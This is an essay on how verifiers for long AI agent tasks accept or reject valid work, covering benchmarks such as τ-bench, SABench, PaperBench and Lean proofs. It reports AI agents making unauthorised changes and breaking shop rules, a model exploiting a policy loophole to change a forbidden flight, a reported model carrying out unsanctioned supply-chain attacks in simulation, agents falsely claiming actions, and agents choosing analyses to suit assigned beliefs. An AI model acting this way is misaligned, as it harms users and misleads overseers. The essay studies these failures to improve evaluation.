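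Long tasks make this expensive. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of the biology toolkit gotree cost $251, so 30 such solutions would cost about $7,500, before anyone checked that they were correct. A cheaper method is to rewrite parts of one correct solution, for example by changing how the ledger stores balances or orders the fields in its replies. Liu and colleagues similarly had a model write correct patches that differed from the developer's. Reading the tests for requirements that the task doesn't state, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench, can also reveal errors that no sample solution triggers. These methods can show that a verifier is too strict, but they don't justify the 10% bound, because the solutions aren't a random sample.

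### When theory guarantees the properties

For some tasks, mathematics can prove that a property is necessary. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe studies in which models derive metamorphic relations from requirements, documentation and code. A model's proposal doesn't establish that such a relation holds for every correct program. In the mathematical planning problems that Li and Hai study, the theory of optimisation supplies relations that are certain to hold. Their July 2026 paper uses tests such as these:

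| Change to the problem | What a correct model must do |
|---|---|
| Add a resource in equal steps, allowing fractional amounts | Each step brings no more benefit than the one before |
| Cut a supply to zero when this makes the problem impossible | Report that no plan works |
| Make one activity extremely expensive | Give the same cost as if the activity were forbidden |
| Set every requirement to zero when the only aim is to reduce costs | Give a cost of zero |
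| Swap all the numbers for two interchangeable products | Give the same best value |

Each test runs only if its conditions hold. For instance, the supply test runs only when the problem is impossible without that supply. This is why the tests rejected none of the 326 correct models.

Li and Hai planted 6,947 single errors in those models to see which ones the tests would miss. They first used each problem's known correct structure to decide which tests applied, then repeated the experiment without it to match the situation of a user who has no reference answer.

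| Planted error | Caught with the known structure | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| A limit in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A missing limit or requirement | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Two products' numbers swapped in one limit | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| A superfluous limit that never affects the result | 0% | 0% |
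| All kinds together, including those not listed | 44.5% | 29.2% |

A reliable list of requirements helps tests catch missing limits. When the known structure guaranteed that removing a supply made the problem impossible, the tests caught all 270 models that had left out the relevant limit. Without that structure, they caught none, because nothing in the model showed that a limit was missing. Similarly, a ledger that fails to handle repeated requests will pass if nobody lists handling them as a requirement.

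Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind cannot catch certain errors. If a faulty model contains an extra limit that never affects the result on any tested input, it gives the same answers as the correct model, so the tests, like any behavioural check, must pass both or fail both.

Another proof concerns a number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as a weight in grams where the model needs kilograms. Raising that number still moves the result in the right direction, so the error passes tests that vary only one number at a time. Swapping all the numbers for two interchangeable products can reveal the error, because only one of them has the wrong unit. In the experiment, the swap test likewise caught nearly all the detected cases of a number ten times too large.

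### The cost of one more property

Each property added to close these gaps may turn a preference into a requirement. For example, the ledger's author might require that an account's list contain only transfers that moved money. This catches a service that shows refused transfers as completed, but it also rejects one that lists them clearly marked as refused, which the instruction allows. A narrower property, that no refused transfer appears as completed, catches the same fault and accepts services that either omit refused transfers or mark them as refused.

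The more properties a set has, the more likely it is that at least one requires something unnecessary. If each property has an independent 5% chance of this, the chance that none does is 36% for 20 properties and 8% for 50.

Li and Hai measured this trade-off when a language model had to work out what each number in a problem meant. As a safeguard, they skipped a test whenever the language model's interpretation of a number conflicted with how the planning model used it. The number of planning models flagged despite giving the right answer fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong planning models that the tests caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

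Researchers reported checks that were too weak in 38 of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review, and checks that rejected correct behaviour in 11. Overly strict checks may be more common than these counts suggest, since researchers who never try alternative correct solutions are unlikely to find false rejections.

An author who doubts a property can keep it but have its failure send the solution to a person for review instead of rejecting it. Li and Hai tried a similar arrangement on 108 faulty models and 60 correct ones, using their proven tests for firm verdicts and a vote of five answers from a language model for warnings. The tests and the vote together flagged 106 of the faulty models. The proven tests caught 63 of these and flagged no correct models, so all the false alarms were warnings.

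## Conditions on side effects and intermediate steps

The ledger's properties apply to the finished program. They don't cover what an agent does to other people's data while it works, and those actions matter once the agent operates a system already in use. Suppose a shop runs the ledger, and its manager asks an agent to refund 2,000 cents to a customer named Ana. The agent mistakenly takes the money from another customer, Ben. It notices the error, returns Ben's money, and pays Ana from the shop's account.

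All the final balances are correct. But Ben's balance was 2,000 cents too low for a minute, and a payment he made in that time could have failed. The ledger's history also contains two transfers that should never have happened.

### The result, the surroundings and the steps

A verifier could judge this run by three different conditions:

| What the verifier examines | Condition for the refund | Does the run meet it? |
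|---|---|---|
| The final state | Ana has 2,000 cents more and the shop 2,000 less | Yes |
| Everything that should have stayed unchanged | All other balances and records are the same as before | No, the history has two extra transfers |
| Every step | Ben's balance never changes | No |

The condition on every step is an invariant, a property that must stay true throughout a run or across every change of state. If *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>T</sub>* are the states of the system from the start of the run to the end, an invariant *I* requires

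*I*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) is true for every *t* from 0 to *T*.

An invariant can also restrict actions, for example by forbidding any refund that the manager hasn't confirmed. The verifier needs a log of the run to check such an invariant, because the final state *s<sub>T</sub>* doesn't show the actions that led to it.

Invariants can reject good work if they cover too much. An agent that reorganises a program may break it for an hour and then repair it. This harms nobody in an isolated container, but a rule that the tests must pass after every edit would fail this valid attempt. Conditions on steps make most sense for effects that matter as soon as they happen, such as payments and messages.

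### Comparison with one annotated end state

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built 165 customer service tasks for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent reads and changes a database through a fixed set of tools. For each task, an annotator recorded the changes that the correct outcome requires. The reward is

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>.

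The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. The agent may look things up in any order and word its messages freely. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that benchmarks of this kind ignore the sequence of tool calls because several sequences can satisfy the same request.

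The annotated database is still a reference answer, so the comparison is fair only if the task has one valid end state. Yao and colleagues therefore write each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is possible. If the instructions didn't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one in each run, and the final databases would differ. They revised the instructions after trial runs, then also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved.

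Even with this care, an agent can find a route that nobody foresaw. In a task from the successor benchmark τ²-bench, a customer wants to change a flight booked in basic economy, which the airline's policy forbids. The expected response is to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model used a different rule, which lets any passenger change cabin. It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flights, and the benchmark scored this as a failure.

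Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but the model's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes the same behaviour as exploiting a loophole. The card also reports that the model stopped once the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. The original policy was unclear, and comparing databases could not have shown what the airline wanted.

Newer benchmarks still use a single end state. For *E-Bench* (2026), a language model changes a database and writes a request that describes the change. The exact difference between the original and changed databases becomes the reference. Three other models then attempt the task, and *E-Bench* keeps it only if at least two produce consistent changes. This filter probably removes many tasks with several valid outcomes, but it can miss one if the models tend to choose the same outcome and an equally good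 agent would choose another.

### Assertions about what changed

AppWorld is a benchmark with nine simulated apps for purposes such as email, shopping and payments. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), each task is tested with a series of assertions. They check that the agent made the requested changes, changed nothing else, and gave the right final answer if the task asks for one.

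The refund shows the difference between the two designs. Suppose the shop has two refund accounts, R1 and R2, each holding 5,000 cents, and the manager lets the agent use either. Ana's account is empty. The annotator happened to use R1, so the reference end state has 3,000 cents in R1, 5,000 in R2 and 2,000 in Ana's account. A verifier in the style of AppWorld would instead make two assertions:

1. The ledger contains a new transfer of 2,000 cents to Ana from either R1 or R2.
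2. Apart from this transfer and its effect on the two balances, nothing in the ledger has changed.

| What the agent does | Final balances of R1, R2 and Ana | Comparison with the reference | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Ana from R1 | 3,000; 5,000; 2,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Pays Ana from R2 | 5,000; 3,000; 2,000 | False rejection | Pass |
| Pays Ana from R1 and also sends Ben 500 cents from R2 | 3,000; 4,500; 2,000 | Fail | Fail |
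| Does nothing | 5,000; 5,000; 0 | Fail | Fail |

If the manager asked for ten such refunds and both accounts had enough money, there would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, valid end states, and the comparison would accept only one of them. Ten pairs of accounts and amounts in the first assertion would cover them all without anyone having to list the combinations.

The comparison's one advantage is that it covers the whole database, so it catches the payment to Ben even though nobody thought of Ben. The assertions catch it only because of the second assertion, which an author can easily forget to write. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of success, under which a run must end in one of a set of acceptable states, with the required changes made and the relevant existing data intact.

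### Correct results with unwanted effects

A test of the requested result checks only a few entries, while an agent may be able to change thousands. AppWorld contains up to 30 million tokens of simulated data, and a request to pay back a friend involves a tiny part of it. If the tests covered only the payment, an agent that also deleted an email or paid a stranger would still pass.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often this happens in ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes that the user has authorised. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* the set of permitted ones, the unauthorised changes are

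*W* \ *A*,

meaning everything in *W* that isn't in *A*. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series. If the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series, the requested meeting is gone, so a test of the result passes. The series cancellation is in *W* but not in *A*.

Eleven models attempted each task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. However, 45 of the tasks are deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. In these tasks the agent should ask before acting, but the goal counts as achieved whatever the agent does. About three quarters of the goal-achieving runs with unauthorised changes come from these tasks. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal made unauthorised changes, which is a better estimate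 of how often a run with a correct result also has an unwanted side effect.

Success rates are also a poor measure of how careful a model is. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Both models are now old, so the difference between them matters more than the rates.

The result depends on which changes count as violations. SABench counts a violation if an agent answers a customer's email about an outage and also comments on the linked internal ticket, though some managers would welcome the comment. Three people who hadn't written the benchmark reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but were split on some others. If only changes visible outside the company count, the overall violation rate falls from 15.2%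 to 7.6%.

A ban on all other changes would also be too strict, because correct work has side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, and building a program creates temporary files. SABench therefore permits a few bookkeeping changes. For an agent that edits code, *Task Success Is Not Enough* suggests a list of files that the agent may change. On a long task, however, nobody may know in advance which files a good solution needs, and a list that is too short would rule out valid designs.

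In a trial with three models, instructing the models to ask for confirmation before making changes cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of runs that achieved the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. A benchmark that measured only success would have recorded the drop in successful runs but not the reduction in unauthorised changes.

Unwanted side effects can be much more serious than a stray comment. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model acted outside the permitted scope of simulated tasks more often than two of its predecessors did.

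### Violations along the way

Comparing the system before and after a run reveals lasting side effects, but it misses those that the agent has undone and any rules it broke while making a permitted change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their benchmark, τ-bench. Its shop requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step can still leave the database in the correct state and earn the full reward.

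Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such violations in τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They define four invariants over a run:

- Every action follows the company's rules.
- Everything the agent says about those rules is true.
- The agent has really done whatever it claims to have done.
- The data it reports match what its tools returned.

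The conditions also require the agent to respect the customer's wishes and answer direct questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes violated at least one condition. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the shop tasks, at 79%, but across all models and tasks, at most 24% of tasks were successful and free of violations in all four trials.

These figures are less certain than those from SABench, where a program compares logged changes with a list. GPT-5 judged most of the conditions here, including for its own runs, and a false remark about a rule disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. Cao and colleagues read 131 of the cases themselves and confirmed that each model had typical failings, but they also found faults in the benchmark, including task definitions that leave out legitimate ways to handle a request. Checking end states in τ-bench can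 therefore reject valid runs as well as accept corrupt ones.

### Milestones and partial credit

A milestone is a condition that a run should meet before it ends, and a verifier can award part of the score for each one. This helps most in long tasks, where complete success is rare. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of 10 stages right, there is about a 40% chance that all eight attempts in a training group fail. With 20 stages, the chance rises to 91%. The model learns nothing from such a group if only complete success is rewarded. If each stage earns part of the score, the attempts usually get different scores, so training can favour the better ones.

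Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld with partial credit, rewarding each run for the share of the task's tests it passed. After training on only 24 scenarios, the model beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. They didn't compare this reward with one for complete success alone, so the result doesn't show how much the partial credit helped.

Partial credit for avoiding side effects can also reward an agent that does nothing, much as the ledger that refuses every transfer satisfies most of the properties. The verifier can avoid this by giving credit for unchanged data only after the agent has made at least one requested change.

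Requiring a milestone can rule out valid runs that never reach it. Let *R* be the set of all valid runs and *M* the set of runs that reach the milestone. The requirement is fair only if every valid run reaches the milestone (*R* ⊆ *M*). This is the condition for a necessary property, applied to runs instead of results.

The condition "wrote the schema first" fails this test for the ledger task because an agent can produce a sound ledger by starting with the network requests and designing the database later, or by storing everything in a log file without ever writing a schema. "Stored data survives a restart" passes because the instruction requires it of every ledger. A verifier can check it by restarting the service, whether the agent used a database server, a single file or a log.

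When the verifier checks also matters. If it restarts the service after four hours, it fails an agent that writes all the code first and starts the service in the seventh hour. It could instead save copies of the container during the run and give credit if any copy meets the condition. Checking only at the end is simpler and doesn't penalize any order of work, but it gives no credit for a feature that worked until the agent broke it.

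Some benchmarks express milestones as actions. One check in *EgoBench* (2026) requires every tool call in the reference solution to appear in the agent's run. The agent can make extra calls, but it fails the check if it uses a different tool to find the same fact, even if it leaves the database in the correct state.

An action is a fair milestone when the specification requires it. For example, a shop may require its staff to confirm a return with the customer, so no valid run can skip that step. Such rules often fix only part of the order of steps. Suppose an agent must check a customer's identity and look up the purchase before paying a refund. The first two steps can come in either order, so two sequences are valid, but a checker that uses a fixed list would accept only one. According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents that use tools, represents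 these rules as a graph of milestones. An arrow from one milestone to another means that the first must come earlier, and steps without an arrow between them can come in either order.

### Scoring every move

The most detailed form of partial credit scores each action. A final reward of 0 after 1,000 actions does not show which action went wrong. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) avoids this problem in three puzzle games by using an oracle. Here, an oracle is a program that can work out the best next moves from any position, rather than one that judges a finished output.

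Let *B*(*s*) be the set of moves that the oracle considers equally good in position *s*. The model's move *a* earns

- +1 if *a* is in *B*(*s*),
- 0 if *a* is legal but not in *B*(*s*),
- −1 if *a* is illegal or unreadable.

In Sudoku, a wrong digit also earns −1. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, separately on each game. The table compares the share of games it solved after this training and after ordinary training, which rewards only a solved game.

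| Game | How the oracle finds the best moves | Before training | Reward for the result | Reward for every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, pushing three boxes to their targets | It searches for all the shortest solutions | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku with 40 blank cells | It knows the solution and prefers the cells with the fewest options | 0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper with 25 cells and five mines | It calculates the probability of a mine in each cell | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

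The improvement is large, but not all of it comes from the rewards. During training, the model proposed four moves in each position and the game continued with one of the best, which led to more promising positions. When trained without this method, the model solved 22.6% of the Sokoban games, still well above 12.2%. The researchers didn't equalise total computing time, and their margins of error cover repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training.

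The oracle has to be accurate. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the rewards of +1 and 0 for a random 20% of legal moves in Sokoban, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% swapped, it was 16.8%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The Sokoban oracle rewards every move that begins a shortest solution, so it doesn't favour one reference path over equally short ones. But it gives no reward to moves that begin only longer solutions. Suppose the model's four proposals receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so training discourages both moves that received 0, even if one is a harmless detour and the other pushes a box into a corner where it is permanently stuck. Penalising detours does little harm in a puzzle, where a shorter solution is at least as good, but in a software task it would penalise an agent for writing thorough tests before the code.

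Few long tasks have an exact oracle for every step. Sokoban has four moves to consider, the rules fix what each one does, and the search takes about a tenth of a second. An agent building the ledger can type any command or edit any line, and no known program can calculate which of these choices still lead to a valid ledger. Such a program could build the ledger itself, so an exact oracle for moves loses the usual advantage that checking is easier than solving.

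Yuan and colleagues tested a substitute on τ²-bench in which a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, suggested three actions at each point, and the model in training, Qwen3-8B, earned +1 for matching one of them. After this training, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 46.4% of trials on airline tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 34.8% after training on results alone. On shop tasks, it succeeded in 55.3% of trials, compared with 43.4%. In telephone support, which it hadn't trained on at all, it succeeded in 22.5% of trials but solved only 4.4% of tasks in all three trials, down from 7.0% before training.

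The researchers gave the stronger model the conversation, the evaluation criteria and the reference actions for each task. A tool call had to match one of the stronger model's suggestions exactly, apart from formatting, so a different but equally valid call scored 0.

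## Research tasks without an executable specification

A program can send requests to a ledger service and check whether it moves the right amount of money. Many research questions have no such test. Suppose someone gives an agent football records and asks whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The agent must decide which players to compare, what else might explain the cards, and which statistical model to use. Competent people make these decisions differently, and the answer can depend on them.

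### Many teams with the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). Estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for light-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

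In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams used the same workflow. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the scans supported a hypothesis.

Correct ledgers can differ in many ways but must all keep the same balances, whereas in these studies even the conclusions differ. At most one answer about the referees can be true, but the data don't show which, so a verifier can fairly require a sound analysis but not a particular conclusion. If it used the majority's answer as its reference, it would fail nine of the 29 teams that analyzed the football data, however good their work was.

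Some of the disagreement among human teams may come from mistakes. AI agents make it easy to repeat such studies and inspect every step. Bertran and colleagues ran four language models 4,946 times on three datasets, including the football dataset. They fixed the exact quantity to estimate so that agents couldn't disagree by measuring different things. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then audited the log of every run, including its own runs, for faults such as invented results. Of these runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. On a question about television news and political views, even the runs that passed differed on the direction of the effect.

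The researchers also varied the agents' instructions, from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging them to search for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the least, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

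Two opposite answers to a research question can both be correct. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that analysed the same trading data from the New York Stock Exchange. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can happen at once if share prices rise. A verifier with +6.1% as its reference answer would reject the second group's answer, although the question didn't specify which measure to use.

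For each hypothesis in this study, one such choice accounted for the largest share of the spread, in one case 95%. A task author who finds that choice can specify it in the instruction, and it may then be fair to accept only a narrow range of answers. But agents don't reveal every possible choice. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents based on Claude Opus chose one kind of statistic, and 87% of the 100 based on Claude Sonnet chose another. No agent made some of the choices that human researchers proposed.

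### Sound analyses chosen for their results

An analysis can be sound and still mislead if someone chose it for its result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a paragraph stating its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one.

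In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened with each round as they explored different statistical models, and widened again when they chose which model to report. Agents assigned a pro-immigration view tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those assigned the opposite view tended to report that immigration lowers it. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

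A language model reviewed the 160 individual reports and passed 137 (86%). In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of the human reviewers passed 31, though they often disagreed. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and nothing about the other 99 models. The verifier therefore needs the log of the run, as it does in the case of the mistaken refund that an agent reversed.

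Reporting only the strongest of many analyses makes an extreme claim much more likely. Suppose a claim counts as extreme if only 5% of sound analyses would produce one as strong. If an agent tries 100 independent sound analyses and reports the strongest, the chance that its claim is extreme rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. Real analyses of one dataset resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but the agent can still find an extreme result without making any error a reviewer could point to.

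Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an *m*-value:

*m* = the probability that a plausible analysis gives a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

To estimate it, they have agents analyze the same question many times and record every analysis. In the human study of immigration and welfare, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an *m* below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if teams had picked their analyses at random. An agent's analysis cost about $1.68, so a verifier could afford a hundred of them.

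A low *m*-value justifies a closer look at the work but is a poor reason to reject it. If most analysts forget to adjust for something important, the one who remembers will get an unusual answer. The estimate also depends on which analyses the agents think of, and the trading study suggests they overlook some.

### A score on hidden data

In some research tasks, the agent must produce something a program can score, such as a model that makes accurate predictions. The verifier withholds part of the data from the agent, runs the agent's model on that part, and passes the model if its score reaches a threshold.

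*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks that score results this way. MLE-Bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. In PostTrainBench, agents improve small language models, which are then scored on question-answering tests. SWE-Marathon's task on matching protein networks also uses a threshold. The agent can use any method, including one the verifier's author doesn't know.

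The score can be high for the wrong reason, though. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop pneumonia, and its records include a column for antibiotics. Doctors often prescribed these after diagnosing pneumonia, so a model can score well by checking that column. It will be useless for a new patient, whose entry is still empty when the hospital needs the prediction. This fault is called leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses.

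Testing the model on held-out patients doesn't expose the leak, since their records have the same column. The verifier's author has to remove such columns, or test the model on records as they stood when the prediction was due. If the dataset has several scans per patient, the author must also keep all of each patient's scans on one side of the train-test split. Otherwise the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. These steps require knowing how the hospital collected the data, which can't be inferred from the score.

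Luck is another problem if the agent can see its hidden score and try again. Suppose the hidden set has 1,000 cases and a model is right 80% of the time in the long run. Its measured score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If the agent submits 100 equally good models whose errors are independent, the best will score about 83% on average. At least one would almost certainly pass a threshold of 82%, even though none should. Similar models make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Bertran and colleagues note that repeated use of one dataset can produce this kind of overfitting even when each step looks sound. The simplest protection is to score only the final submission, on data the agent has never received feedback about.

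### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can check the argument itself. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can confirm each step. For a given formal statement, it accepts any valid proof, however long or strange, and few verifiers come as close to accepting every valid solution and rejecting every invalid one. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems, for example, requires only that a solution be correct and pass its tests, not that anyone be able to read or reuse it.

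An author can mark a missing step in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", so a verifier has to search for it. Quartz (2026) reported that the word appeared nowhere in the formal proofs of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026.

A harder problem is making sure that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. An old conjecture holds that infinitely many primes *p* have another prime at *p* + 2. The first statement below expresses it correctly, and the second changes one connecting word:

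1. For every *n* there is a *p* such that *p* ≥ *n* and both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime.
2. For every *n* there is a *p* such that, if *p* ≥ *n*, then both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime.

The second is trivial to prove. For any *n* above zero, we choose *p* = 0, which makes the condition *p* ≥ *n* false and the implication therefore true. For *n* = 0, we choose *p* = 3, since 3 and 5 are prime. The proof is valid, so Lean would accept it, but it would make no progress on the conjecture. Lean's conventions can also mislead a careless author. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in its natural numbers.

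The risk of formalising the wrong question is small if an expert writes the formal statement and the agent supplies only the proof, but it grows if one model does both. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the August results also formalised them. If the model misread a problem, it could formalise and prove the wrong statement, so someone who knows the field still has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

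OpenAI published a much larger collection in October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. A family may contain several proofs of the same theorem. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 main results have one.

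| | Main results with a Lean proof (about 42%) | Main results without one (about 58%) |
|---|---|---|
| What a computer has checked | Every step from the formal assumptions to the formal conclusion | None of the proof |
| What mathematicians must still check | Whether the formal statement matches the claim, and whether the result is new and important | All of this, and every step of the proof |

OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might have problems. The day after the release, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, some of them to repair faulty arguments. A complete Lean proof can't contain a sign error, but a reader can easily miss one in mathematical prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, also says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

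OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This selection gives no reason to doubt that the formalised results are correct. A valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed, whereas a statistical result becomes less convincing with every analysis that the author tried and left out. Selection is riskier for the unformalised results, because a wrong proof is more likely to be selected if its error is hard to see.

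A proof can also be correct without improving mathematicians' understanding. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) distinguishes checking a proof from understanding the ideas that make it work. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release also insist that human understanding remains necessary. Lean is therefore a poor verifier for tasks that ask for an explanation, though it works well for those that ask for a proof.

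### A rubric taken from one paper

Most research doesn't end in a proof or a single score, so many evaluators use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies one by one. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) uses rubrics for 20 machine learning papers. The agent receives a paper and must reproduce its results by writing code from scratch. The verifier runs the code on a fresh machine, then a language model grades the submission against a rubric that the agent hasn't seen.

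Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. It is a tree that divides a broad goal, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, into smaller and smaller requirements. Across the 20 papers, the trees end in 8,316 criteria that a submission either meets or fails. Some concern the code, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The score of each higher requirement is the weighted average

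*s* = Σ*w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*,

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of a requirement directly below it and *w<sub>i</sub>* its weight. If one branch has a weight of 3 and a score of 50%, and another a weight of 1 and a score of 100%, the requirement above them scores 62.5%.

Starace and colleagues point out that a submission that meets all the lower requirements has also met the one above them. The lower requirements are therefore sufficient, but many aren't necessary, so valid submissions can be rejected. For example, one paper in the set predicts which examples a language model will forget when engineers correct its mistakes. One requirement for this paper is a set of predictions from a particular model on a particular dataset, scored by exact match. A different way to predict forgetting might work better but would fail this requirement.

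Grading the agent on the paper's specific choices is mostly fair in PaperBench, just as a strict parity test is fair in a migration. The task is to replicate the paper, the agent can read it, and its authors supplied notes on unclear points. The same rubric would be a bad verifier for an agent given only the research question, because it would require the agent to match every choice in the paper.

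Even for replication, some criteria require more than careful work can guarantee. One is met only if removing a certain part of the forecasting method makes its scores worse on average in every setup. If the original finding was partly luck, an honest replication would lose this credit. The criterion could instead require the agent to run the comparison and report the result correctly, whatever it is.

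The judge makes mistakes too. The researchers tested several language models on submissions that experts had graded, and one of the most accurate, OpenAI's o1, gave the right verdict on 84% of criteria. Suppose a judge is wrong 16% of the time, whether or not the submission meets a criterion. A submission that meets 20% of the criteria would then get a score of

0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 30%.

Random grading errors tend to average out over hundreds of criteria per paper, but this upward shift remains. The best agent in the original tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 21.0%, so errors of this size could matter a good deal. The judge for that score was o3-mini, a cheaper model of similar accuracy. Current judges are probably better, although a model in training may also learn to exploit them.

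### Necessary conditions first, then a grade

A weighted average can give substantial credit to useless work. Suppose an agent writes instructions for a milling machine that describe exactly the right shape for a metal part but would crash the tool into the machine. If getting the shape right and avoiding collisions each counted for half, the instructions would score 50%.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, avoid this in a benchmark of 1,490 task cases drawn from projects that professionals had completed. Their most common scoring method is

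*r* = *g* × *q*,

where *g* is 1 if the result meets the basic conditions and 0 otherwise, and *q* is a grade between 0 and 1. In the milling task, a collision makes *g* zero. If there is none, *q* depends on how closely the cut surface matches the required shape. Many different tool paths can earn full marks.

The first factor must contain only conditions that every valid result meets. "No collision" qualifies, and so does "the file opens in the expected program" if the task names the format. A condition that only describes good practice belongs in the grade, so that a result with a different but sound choice loses a few points instead of all of them.

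Sun and colleagues reject any task that could be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right. When they can't avoid using a language model, for instance to judge a video, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions about the evidence and have a program add up the answers. These rules make the verdicts more reliable but restrict the kind of work they can include. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task. Their suitable version replaces this open design problem with reproducing an existing game, so that a program can compare the copy with the original.

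The benchmark reports the average grade and the share of tasks with full credit, which can differ widely. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on the easiest tasks but got full credit on only 38.1% of them. On the hardest tasks, it averaged 11.2% and got full credit on none. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

### What the original authors saw

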